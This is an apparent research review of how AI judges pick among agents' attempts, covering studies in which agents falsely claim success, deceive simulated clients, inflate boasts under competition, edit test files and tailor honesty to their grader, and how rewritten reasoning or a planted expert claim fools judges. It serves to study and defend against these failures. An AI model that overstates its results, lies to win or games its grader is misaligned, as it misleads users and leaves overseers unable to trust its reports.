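*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 conversations from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer who wants to change a flight or return an order, for example. A program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and failed 1,730 times.

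Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Advani labeled an attempt a false success if the message contained only claims of success, an honest failure if it contained only admissions of failure, and ambiguous otherwise. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 attempts from the first two groups.

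| Domain | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The airline and retail rates are close to the 50% assumed in the earlier example of a judge that believes every claim of success. At the telecom rate, that judge would choose a correct attempt from a set of four 74% of the time instead of 45%.

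In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, which may discourage or correct false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only tau2-bench domain where the customer can do this, and it differs from the others in other ways too. Telecom also produced only 15 false successes.

Rates also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model is trained to reason at length before it answers, but in its false successes the reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check that it had.

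In the second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents do jobs in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, then write "success" or "fail" to a database, so no one has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed attempts with such an entry, the entry was "success" in 75.8%. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail". The figure also leaves out 1,042 attempts by these two designs that stopped without writing anything. Counting them as failures would lower the share of false successes to about 49%.

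### How well judges tell false success from true success

Advani gave five judges about 300 of the tau2-bench conversations, split roughly evenly among false successes, honest failures and true successes. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, from 0 to 1. Advani converted each answer into a failure score, so "not completed" with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.8, and "completed" with the same confidence scores 0.2.

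AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well such a score separates two groups. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen false success has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1, random guessing gets 0.5, and a judge that tends to rank the groups the wrong way round gets less than 0.5. The measure needs no cutoff between "pass" and "fail", and it doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

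| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | All the agent's words removed | Full transcript and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |

No judge did better than 0.64 under any prompt. Two other prompts, a checklist and an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn, were no better. The task specification lists the actions the benchmark expects, so a judge that had it could in principle compare them with the agent's tool calls. Having the specification helped two of the three judges that received it, but only a little.

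Removing the closing message raised the judges' average AUROC from 0.53 to 0.56. The rise should have been much larger if the message were what hid the failures. With about 100 conversations in each group, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the rise could easily be chance. A small effect makes sense because agents that really issue a refund also announce it. The announcement therefore can't help a judge tell the two groups apart, and doing so is just as hard without it.

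### False success against honest failure

A claim of success should matter more when the rival attempt admits failure. Advani also computed the AUROC for false successes against honest failures, and it was between 0.18 and 0.30 for all five judges on all five prompts that every judge received. Given a random false success and a random honest failure, a judge would therefore favor the false success 70% to 82% of the time. This resembles the choice between agents B and C in the logout example, except that Advani's pairs come from different tasks.

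Advani concludes that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. For three of the judges, conversations with phrases claiming success had average failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than conversations with phrases admitting failure. But the judges preferred false successes even under the prompts that removed the closing message or everything the agent wrote, so something other than the agent's wording must have contributed. An agent that gives up probably makes different tool calls from one that continues and gets the order wrong, and a judge can see that difference without the agent's prose.

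A judge is also right to give an honest failure a high failure score. Its mistake is giving a low failure score to the false success, which a user would notice only after the refund failed to arrive.

The AppWorld results support the idea that judges respond to actions as well as words. In these tests, the judges saw the agent's calls to the apps, sometimes with the task, but no closing message. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC for distinguishing false successes from honest failures was between 0.27 and 0.37, so it still tended to favor the false successes. Advani suggests that longer and more complex sequences of calls looked more like finished work. All of these attempts had failed, so the figures don't measure how well a judge recognizes correct work.

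Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing message as a confident report of success, leaving the tool calls and everything else unchanged. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became an assurance that the refund had gone through. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 (24%) of the 45 conversations with an explicit admission of failure. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 39%.

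This is direct evidence that a false claim can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Still, the two judges kept their verdicts about three quarters of the time when the claim in the message was reversed.

### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the conversations. The classifier caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged the 10% of conversations it scored as most suspicious. The best judge caught 13% at the same flag rate.

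The gap is smaller than those two figures suggest, because they seem to come from different mixes of conversations. The published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the conversations in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of conversations are false successes, flagging 10% of all conversations can catch at most 22% of the false successes, and flagging at random would catch 10%. The judge did badly, but this limit meant it could not have reached 72%. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and the classifier still does better on it, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training against the best judge's 0.64.

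Some of the classifier's advantage could come from the labels, because only failed attempts had to contain phrases such as "has been" to count as false successes. To test for this, Advani removed the 30 most informative words and phrases, and the result hardly changed. Training the classifier on everything except the closing message also made little difference. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC dropped to about 0.67.

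The classifier missed false successes in the rewritten conversations more often than the judges did. All 50 of these conversations were false successes, yet the classifier rated only 10 as more likely than not to be false successes. Advani counts those 10 as the classifier's errors, but they appear to be the ones it classified correctly.

### Failed patches that judges accept without any claim

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examines whether developers can use a fixed judge to compare successive versions of an agent. The main data are patches from 35 versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that developers have run with many models. Each version attempted the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, but no transcript, test results or message from the agent. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's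 tests.

| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median agent) | Range across agents | Correct patches rejected (median agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2% to 69% | 22.2% |

A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, so Li reports its results separately.

These judges accepted a large share of failed work without reading any claim about it, so a high false acceptance rate isn't evidence that claims persuade them. It still limits their accuracy. If half of the attempts are correct, the median rates above imply a maximum accuracy of 58% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 57% for GPT-5 mini and 66% for GPT-6 Sol.

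Some of the failed patches that the judges accepted may have been acceptable. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. GPT-5.5 was given the maintainers' fix but not the test results, and it disputed the failing grade for 41 of the patches (23%). In 18 of those cases, it flagged the tests as possibly stricter than the issue required. Adjusting for such disputes lowered the judges' average false acceptance rates by only two to four percentage points.

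### Stronger agents' failures

The judges accepted failed patches from stronger agents more often. For each agent, Li measured the difference between how often a judge accepted its failed patches and how often the same judge accepted other agents' failed patches on the same issues. The rank correlation between this difference and the agent's success rate averaged 0.82 across the three judges, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After adjusting for which issues each agent failed, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

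A follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, gave an average correlation of 0.94. This shows that the pattern extends to other agents, but the follow-up used the same 250 issues and so did not test other tasks. On web tasks with expert labels, the correlation was also positive for all 15 automatic evaluators Li examined, although that data covered only four agents.

The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but false acceptance rose faster, so the judges got worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones as agents improved. A plausible explanation is that a strong model's wrong patch looks more like a correct one. If so, in a pool that mixes models, as Cursor's can, a judge might choose a strong model's wrong patch over a weaker model's correct one. The judge could then appear to be rewarding confident reports, but the judges here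 had no reports to read.

The false acceptance rate was also 38 to 48 points higher on issues that no other agent had solved than on issues that all the others had solved. Judges were therefore most lenient where a pool was least likely to contain a correct attempt. Li had predicted the opposite, because on the web tasks judges accepted failures more often when other agents had solved the task.

### A randomized test of the agent's message

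Li then tested directly whether the agent's closing message raises false acceptance. The test used 21 of the mini-SWE-agent versions and 100 issues, which makes 2,100 combinations of agent and issue. Each judge assessed every patch three times, in random order:

- with the patch alone
- with the patch and the agent's own final message about it
- with the patch and a final message that the same agent had written about a different issue

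The third version is a placebo, which adds text unrelated to the patch but written in the agent's usual style and with its usual confidence. If the placebo had raised acceptance as much as the real message did, the cause would have been the style or the mere presence of a message, not what the agent said about this patch.

About 820 of the patches had failed. For these, the false acceptance rate changed as follows, in percentage points:

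| Judge | Own message instead of none | 95% interval | Own message instead of placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 | +0.7 |

None of the changes is distinguishable from zero, and two of the three go against the prediction Li fixed in advance. The intervals include average increases of up to about 1 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge. The message didn't help the judges either. Their acceptance of correct patches fell by less than half a point. The partial results for Claude Opus 5.5 were also inconclusive.

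An average can hide differences between agents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the effect ranged from a 20-point decrease for one agent to an 11-point increase for another, and a test for differences between agents gave p = 0.03. There was no sign of such differences with the other two judges. Li ran many comparisons of this kind and calls this one exploratory.

### Whether the two studies conflict

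Li's test can't contradict Advani's most striking results, because those results don't measure the effect of a claim. A judge can fail to notice that a refund never happened whether or not the agent claims it did, much as Li's judges failed to notice faulty patches. Advani's rewriting experiment, in which confident wording changed 24% of verdicts, does conflict with Li's finding of almost no average change.

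The two studies differ most in what the judges compared. Advani replaced an admission of failure with a claim of success, while Li compared an agent's ordinary message with no message at all. An agent that submits a patch presumably thinks it works, or at least wants it to pass, so a judge may learn little from reading "I fixed the issue". An admission of failure is more informative, so removing one could affect the judge much more than adding a claim of success. In the earlier experiments on style, hedges similarly hurt more than emphasis helped.

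Li's average also covers all the messages, whatever they claimed. Suppose 80% of them claimed success and raised acceptance by 2 points, while the other 20% mentioned problems and lowered it by 8. The average effect would be zero, but a judge choosing between the two kinds would favor the claims of success by 10 points. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* sorted file reviews by whether they were accurate, but Li did not sort the messages this way, so the test can't rule out that opposite effects canceled out.

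Li's judges could also see the finished work. A patch is short and complete, so a judge can check it line by line against the issue. In customer service, a judge has to infer the state of a database from a long series of tool calls, so it may rely more on the agent's account.

Acceptance also had less room to rise in Li's test than in Advani's. Two of Li's judges already accepted about two thirds of failed patches from a typical agent, so a persuasive message could change the verdict on only the remaining third. Advani's experiment began with conversations in which the agent had admitted failure.

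Li's judges were mostly newer than Advani's and may be harder to fool, but they don't seem much better at judging customer service. Li also ran four judges on full conversations from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. On the retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol accepted correct work only 11 percentage points more often than failed work, and GPT-5 mini 13 points more often. For a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, either gap is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.56, no better than most of Advani's judges. GPT-6 Sol did badly partly because it enforced a rule that the benchmark ignores. It rejected many successful conversations because the agent had called a tool and written to the customer in the same turn, which the company's policy forbids.

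Differences in the prompt make such comparisons less certain. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes an experiment that varied both what a judge saw and what it had to do. One judge read only the agent's reply. When the researchers reran it on the same replies two months later, with a different answer format, the share of certain hidden faults it flagged changed by up to 54 percentage points. A gap between two studies with different prompts may therefore have little to do with the agents' claims.

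### Rewriting the agent's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) uses the same approach as Advani's rewriting experiment on a much larger scale. A team from the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois collected 800 attempts at web tasks, in which agents wrote down their reasoning before each action. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning but kept every action and screenshot the same. Nine judges then decided whether each attempt had succeeded.

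In one case, the task was to book a hot spring package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected the wrong date and marked the attempt as a failure. The rewritten reasoning included claims that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed it. The judge then marked the attempt as a success, even though it still had the record of the click.

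The team compared five ways of rewriting. Two changed only the style, by making the agent sound more competent or more careful. The other three changed the content, by inventing progress, blaming the website for problems that had not occurred, or redefining the task. Inventing progress raised the false acceptance rate the most, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, while sounding more competent raised it by 5 to 10.

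GPT-4o's figures imply that it accepted about 29% of failed attempts with the original reasoning and 56% with the invented progress. If half of the attempts in a pool were correct, the judge accepted 80% of those, and only failed attempts contained invented progress, the maximum accuracy of its picks would fall from 73% to 59%.

Judges that were better at interpreting images, such as o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, were harder to mislead. o4-mini's false acceptance rate rose by 7.5 points, though that more than doubled a low starting rate. Poor vision only partly explains the effect, because GPT-4o's false acceptance rate still rose by 17.5 points when it had written descriptions of the screenshots instead of the images.

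The team also ran a more natural version, with two agents based on GPT-5 mini that differed only in how their instructions told them to reason. One described problems plainly, and the other used confident language and played problems down. They succeeded about equally often on 50 tasks, but GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 points and GPT-4o by 23. Because the instructions might have changed what the agents did as well as what they wrote, the team also ran the controlled version.

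These results fit Advani's better than Li's, and the design shows that the text caused the change. But the inventions were deliberate and ran through the whole transcript, next to the evidence the judge was supposed to check, so a single closing message may have less influence. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, and each gave a verdict on one attempt at a time.

### A claim from someone other than the agent

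False claims about an attempt can sway even judges that can run code and query databases. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on tasks involving databases, files, web research, command lines and software issues. Each judge first gave a verdict without any hint. The researchers then added one sentence stating that a domain expert had reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite verdict. When the original verdict was correct, and the added sentence therefore false, the sentence overturned the verdict up to 40% of the time, depending on the judge and the task.

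When the false sentence misled a judge, the judge had often investigated and stated the correct conclusion before deferring to the expert. This happened in 67% of such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the attempt overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

False claims of failure misled the judges more often than false claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks. On the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, claims of success misled them more often. Brown and colleagues suspect that the agents' own passing tests made it hard to persuade a judge to abandon a favorable verdict. Li found that agents' messages had no effect on average for issues from the same benchmark, so who makes the claim may matter. In a related test, claims attributed to an expert had the largest effect and claims attributed to another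 AI judge the smallest. Claims also had only about half their usual effect when they appeared mid-transcript as if the agent had written them.

An orchestrator may repeat a subagent's claim to the judge, for example that "attempt 2 fixed the bug and passed all tests". The judge might then give the claim more weight than it would in the subagent's own report, because the claim now comes from whoever gives the judge its instructions, though no one has tested this.

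### Verifiers that choose among real attempts

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a judge choose among rival attempts at one task, unlike the experiments described so far. They varied how much of each attempt the judge could see, but not what the agent claimed. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct and incorrect coding attempts to predict whether an attempt was correct. This verifier then picked the best of 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the issues, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4%.

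| What the verifier saw | Issues solved by its pick | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 37.6% | 11% |
| Patch and transcript, without the agent's written reasoning | 41.4% | 23% |
| Patch and full transcript | 42.8% | 28% |

Seeing the agent's reasoning improved the verifier's picks slightly, by 1.4 points or about seven issues. If the verifier had just rewarded confidence, the reasoning should have made its picks worse. But a trained verifier's data includes many confident attempts labelled as wrong, so it could learn how far to trust an agent's account. A general-purpose model that has only been given a prompt has had no such training on the agents it judges.

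Jain and colleagues emphasise the risk more than the gain. They examined a case in which the verifier wrongly accepted a failed attempt at an issue in SymPy, a mathematics library. They measured the verifier's attention, which indicates how heavily a model draws on each part of its input. The two passages that received the most attention were the agent's own statements that it had "successfully reproduced the issue" and that the fix worked. Attention is an imperfect guide to what drives a model's output, and this is a single example. The example is compatible with the small average gain, because reading the agent's account could help on most issues and still lead the verifier to choose a false success on others.

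## Simulated competitions in which agents adapt

A judge's verdict can change how agents behave later in at least four ways. Developers can train a model on the winning attempts. An agent can read the result and rewrite its own instructions. An agent can also store a winning attempt in memory and imitate it on the next task. An orchestrator can send more work to the models that win. Researchers have simulated the first two, and false claims usually became more common, though it is much less clear that the false claims caused attempts to win.

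### The Bidding Arena

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market, the Bidding Arena, where two agents compete for a client's contract. Each of its 50 scenarios has a public request and a private profile of what each bidder can really do. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs 10 days but can't go below $6,500. An honest bidder would have to admit to missing either the deadline or the budget.

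GPT-4o plays the client and receives only the bidders' statements. It is instructed to consider whether the bidders "explicitly promise to meet the constraints", which offers better terms, and which sounds trustworthy. Another copy of GPT-4o acts as an auditor, comparing the bidders' statements with their private profiles. Two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time and mostly agreed with the auditor too.

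To adapt, an agent reviews a session, including its rival's statements and the client's feedback, and works out why it won or lost. It then rewrites its own instructions. The team allowed only one such revision. In the main test, the starting instructions told bidders to highlight their strengths and didn't mention deception:

| Model | Bids won before | Bids won after | Turns with a falsehood before | Turns with a falsehood after |
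|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Both figures rose for all six models, and Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy" in such markets. One round of adaptation can't establish that, because a strategy is stable only if honest rivals can't displace it over many rounds. Competition also didn't introduce the deception, since 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model, contained at least one falsehood before any adaptation.

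The extra falsehoods also don't seem to account for most of the extra wins. In a separate condition, bidders had explicit permission to misrepresent themselves. Before adapting, they made false statements in 67% of turns on average, slightly more than the 63% that bidders without permission reached after adapting. Yet they won only 7% of bids, compared with 37% for the adapted bidders. DeepSeek-V3.2 also had the largest increase in falsehoods but the smallest increase in wins. The rewritten instructions must have helped in some other way, perhaps by steering agents towards the client's criteria or towards more useful lies.

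The win rates are hard to interpret. Before adaptation, the two bidders' rates add up to only about 8% on average, although the client's instructions require it to name a winner. The published tables don't account for the other sessions. In a separate test where bidders debated over several turns, the two rates always add up to 100%. If the client also named a winner every time after adaptation, GPT-5's 48% would mean that it and its rival won roughly equally often.

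The measure of deception has a similar problem. The figures from before adaptation match those for a test in which each bidder made a single statement. With only one statement per bidder, the share of turns with a falsehood should equal the share of sessions with one, but for GPT-5 the shares are 64% and 94%. The direction of the change in deception is therefore more reliable than its size.

In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three models, some agents adapted after being advised not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini won every bid with this advice, but the advised agents still made false statements in about 40% of turns. Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five falsehoods per session with the advice, compared with about 3.7 for agents that adapted without it. The agents' original instructions still permitted deception, so the experiment doesn't show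 how well honest bidders would do.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether a strategy an agent developed in one scenario worked in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with advice to deceive. Qwen won 67% of the time with advice to be honest, still far above the 11% to 22% for agents that hadn't adapted.

In all of these tests, the client could not verify anything and never learned whether the shop was finished on time, so a false promise hurt the bidder only if it sounded implausible. The closest equivalent in best-of-N selection is a judge that reads only the agents' reports. A judge that can inspect a patch or run tests would give agents less reason to exaggerate, at least about anything it checks.

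### Telling agents that only one can win

Agents can also change their behaviour because their instructions mention a contest, without learning from any earlier result. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) propose answers over several rounds, during which they could read one another's earlier proposals. In the competitive version, the instructions described a zero-sum game with one winner, in which the loser would be "removed from the platform".

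A language model then scored the proposals for "puffery", meaning grand and unverifiable claims about the agent's own ideas or abilities. The team measured accuracy on search questions with known answers. For research proposals and persuasive essays, it checked factual claims against web searches and scored them from 0 to 1.

| Task and measure | No competition | Competition | Competition with a fair judge |
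|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions: puffery | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Search questions: accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Research proposals: puffery | 0.74 | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: puffery | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Competition more than tripled puffery on every task, and the proposals became less accurate. Puffery rose most in absolute terms on the open-ended tasks, which had no known answer to check boasts against.

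The "fair judge" commented on the proposals after each round and scored them on criteria related to the task. This reduced puffery, though not to the level seen without competition, and improved factuality on the open-ended tasks. But accuracy on the search questions fell by half. The judge had no reference answers for these questions, and one of its four criteria was how much confidence an answer showed. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that are sometimes necessary in hard searches.

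When a biased judge always praised the same agent, the models flattered more, especially Gemini, Grok and Claude, and puffery rose slightly for o3 and Grok. In another version, the agents voted to eliminate the worst proposal. This reduced puffery in the essays from 1.80 to 1.03, but the voting became more strategic. By the third round, agents more often said they wanted to win and more often criticised rivals to protect themselves.

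These results show that the wording of instructions and feedback can change how much a model boasts, but not how much it would boast in an ordinary best-of-N run. The threat of removal is extreme, and the experiment has no milder condition in which agents learn only that a judge will keep the best answer. Agents in a best-of-N run also usually can't read their rivals' work. Since no agent carried anything over from one debate to the next, the experiment measures how agents respond to being told about competition, not the effect of repeated selection.

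### Training on the winning messages

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, voted on them. The researchers then trained the model on the message that got more votes, along with the reasoning the model had written before it.

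GPT-4o compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles to find false claims. The researchers tested the models on items they hadn't seen in training:

| Task | Model | Messages with false claims before | After | Trained model's win rate against the untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 50.1% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% |
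| Elections | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 52.4% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 55.4% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 52.8% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. A second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, gave a similar pattern. With that method, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78. A sales pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, a detail not in the product description.

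El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can look dramatic because the starting rates are low. Qwen's false sales claims rose by 57%, which is about five more per thousand pitches. Each task had 1,024 test items. If each model wrote one message per item, only Qwen's increase on social media is clearly larger than chance would produce.

The link between false claims and winning is also inconsistent. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more popular, while Llama's became only slightly less accurate but much more popular. In the social media simulation, Llama won more often while making fewer false claims. A model can therefore learn to please an audience without learning to mislead it.

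The trained models were compared only with untrained ones. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from the extra training itself. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in appeal wasn't limited to simulated customers. As in the Bidding Arena, though, the audience had no way to check what it read.

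### Training against a grader

Developers train large models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent may therefore have adapted to being judged before anyone enters it in a best-of-N run.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests two reasons why o3, an earlier model, sometimes said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. According to OpenAI, models can learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward, and some deception may instead come from the text used at the start of training.

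Halstead and Westover, two outside researchers, suggest a more specific cause. If the model that scores answers during training isn't shown the reasoning behind them, it can't always detect lies about how the model being trained reached them. In one of their tests, o3 had to look for factors of a large number and often falsely claimed to have searched exhaustively. Removing a comment that implied the number was prime made this lie much less common, although o3 still nearly always concluded that the number was prime.

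The results of changing the reward give OpenAI's explanation some support. During training, OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. In coding tests, GPT-5's deception rate was 17%, compared with 47% for o3. When browsing tools were broken, it was 11%, compared with 61% for o3. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The improvement may also be narrow, since Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 usually failed to report a broken file-reading tool.

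Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide stronger evidence that training can make a model follow its grader. A model that does what its grader rewards looks the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the two agree. To tell these apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one thing and the developers or users another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy does what its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

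They applied this to four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The first tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made them more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

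The next test concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the job without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

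In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded, and the late version usually did what it believed the grader would reward. Its rate of broken promises was already close to 87% before it saw any of the invented documents, so the belief that changed its behaviour was that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to regulators, produced the same pattern.

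Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained with rewards for passing coding tests. That model had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one choice of coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap rose much less between the original Kimi K2.5 and a similarly trained version, from 2 to 15 points.

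The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and the versions tested were not the one OpenAI released. The researchers also didn't measure whether agents' final reports became more exaggerated. Still, a model that adjusts its honesty to its grader could plausibly do the same for a judge that chooses among attempts. It could overstate its success if it believes that the judge rewards finished work, or become more honest if it believes that the judge penalises false claims.

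### Memory and routing

There is less evidence on the other two routes from a verdict to later behaviour. In ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from past attempts, a judge's mistakes can enter an agent's memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents that revise their own memory, tools or workflow can develop harmful habits, including exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. This happened even with agents built on top models.

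*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines a process similar to copying winning attempts. Agents save attempts that received good feedback and retrieve the most similar ones to guide new decisions. The tests compare how often agents respond unsafely with and without these memories. Unsafe responses aren't the same as overclaims, so this work supports the general mechanism but not the specific claim that reusing winning attempts makes agents exaggerate.

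Routing could spread exaggeration without changing any model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that decided whether a faster model or a slower reasoning model should answer. It trained the router continuously on signals that included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and measured correctness. If users preferred the more boastful model, such a router could send it more of the work, much as exaggerators multiply in the earlier copying example. Training on correctness should push the other way when the boasts are false. Whether routing favours overstatement in practice is an open question.

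### Agents that may not know they are competing

An agent in a one-off best-of-N run may not know that it has rivals. It may be told only to fix the logout test, and its work may end before a judge compares the attempts. Unless the system tells the agent about the contest or saves the result, the agent can't respond to the competition as the bidders and debaters did. Without either, judging could affect its report only through earlier training.

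Such training could matter even when nothing in the task mentions a judge. In a post on what it calls "metagaming", OpenAI reports that as reinforcement learning progressed, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task might be graded or overseen, in games and tests of ability as well as tests of alignment. Some of this awareness may not appear in a transcript. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8, from monitoring its internal activity during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was tracking a grader, although neither the prompts nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

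An agent with this habit might overstate its success whether it is one of eight competing agents or working alone, so the user could get an inflated account even when the exaggeration doesn't change which attempt wins.

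## Trials of remedies

The best-supported remedy is to give the judge evidence that the agent did not write, such as the results of running its code. Most trials counted how often the judge picked a correct attempt, not how often an overstated claim won, so the gains they report may have come from something other than catching false claims.

### Running tests

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses among patches without reading the agents' reports. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes ten attempts. Each attempt produces a patch and a script that tests for the bug, and the model revises both after seeing the results of running them. The system then runs all ten tests on all ten patches and keeps the three that pass the most tests. Finally, a model writes new tests to tell those three apart, sees the results and picks one.

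| How the system chose | Issues solved | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 45.8% | 0% |
| A model read all ten patches | 52.0% | 26% |
| Most tests passed | 53.0% | 30% |
| Tests chose three, a model read them | 55.6% | 41% |
| Tests chose three, a model wrote and ran more tests | 57.4% | 48% |
| Perfect pick | 69.8% | 100% |

A lenient test does little harm in this vote, because a test that passes every patch adds one point to each. The vote fails when several agents misread the issue in the same way, because their wrong patches will then pass one another's tests.

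The whole run cost about $2,292, or $4.58 per issue. Final selection accounted for only 5.8% of that, though writing the tests took another 19%.

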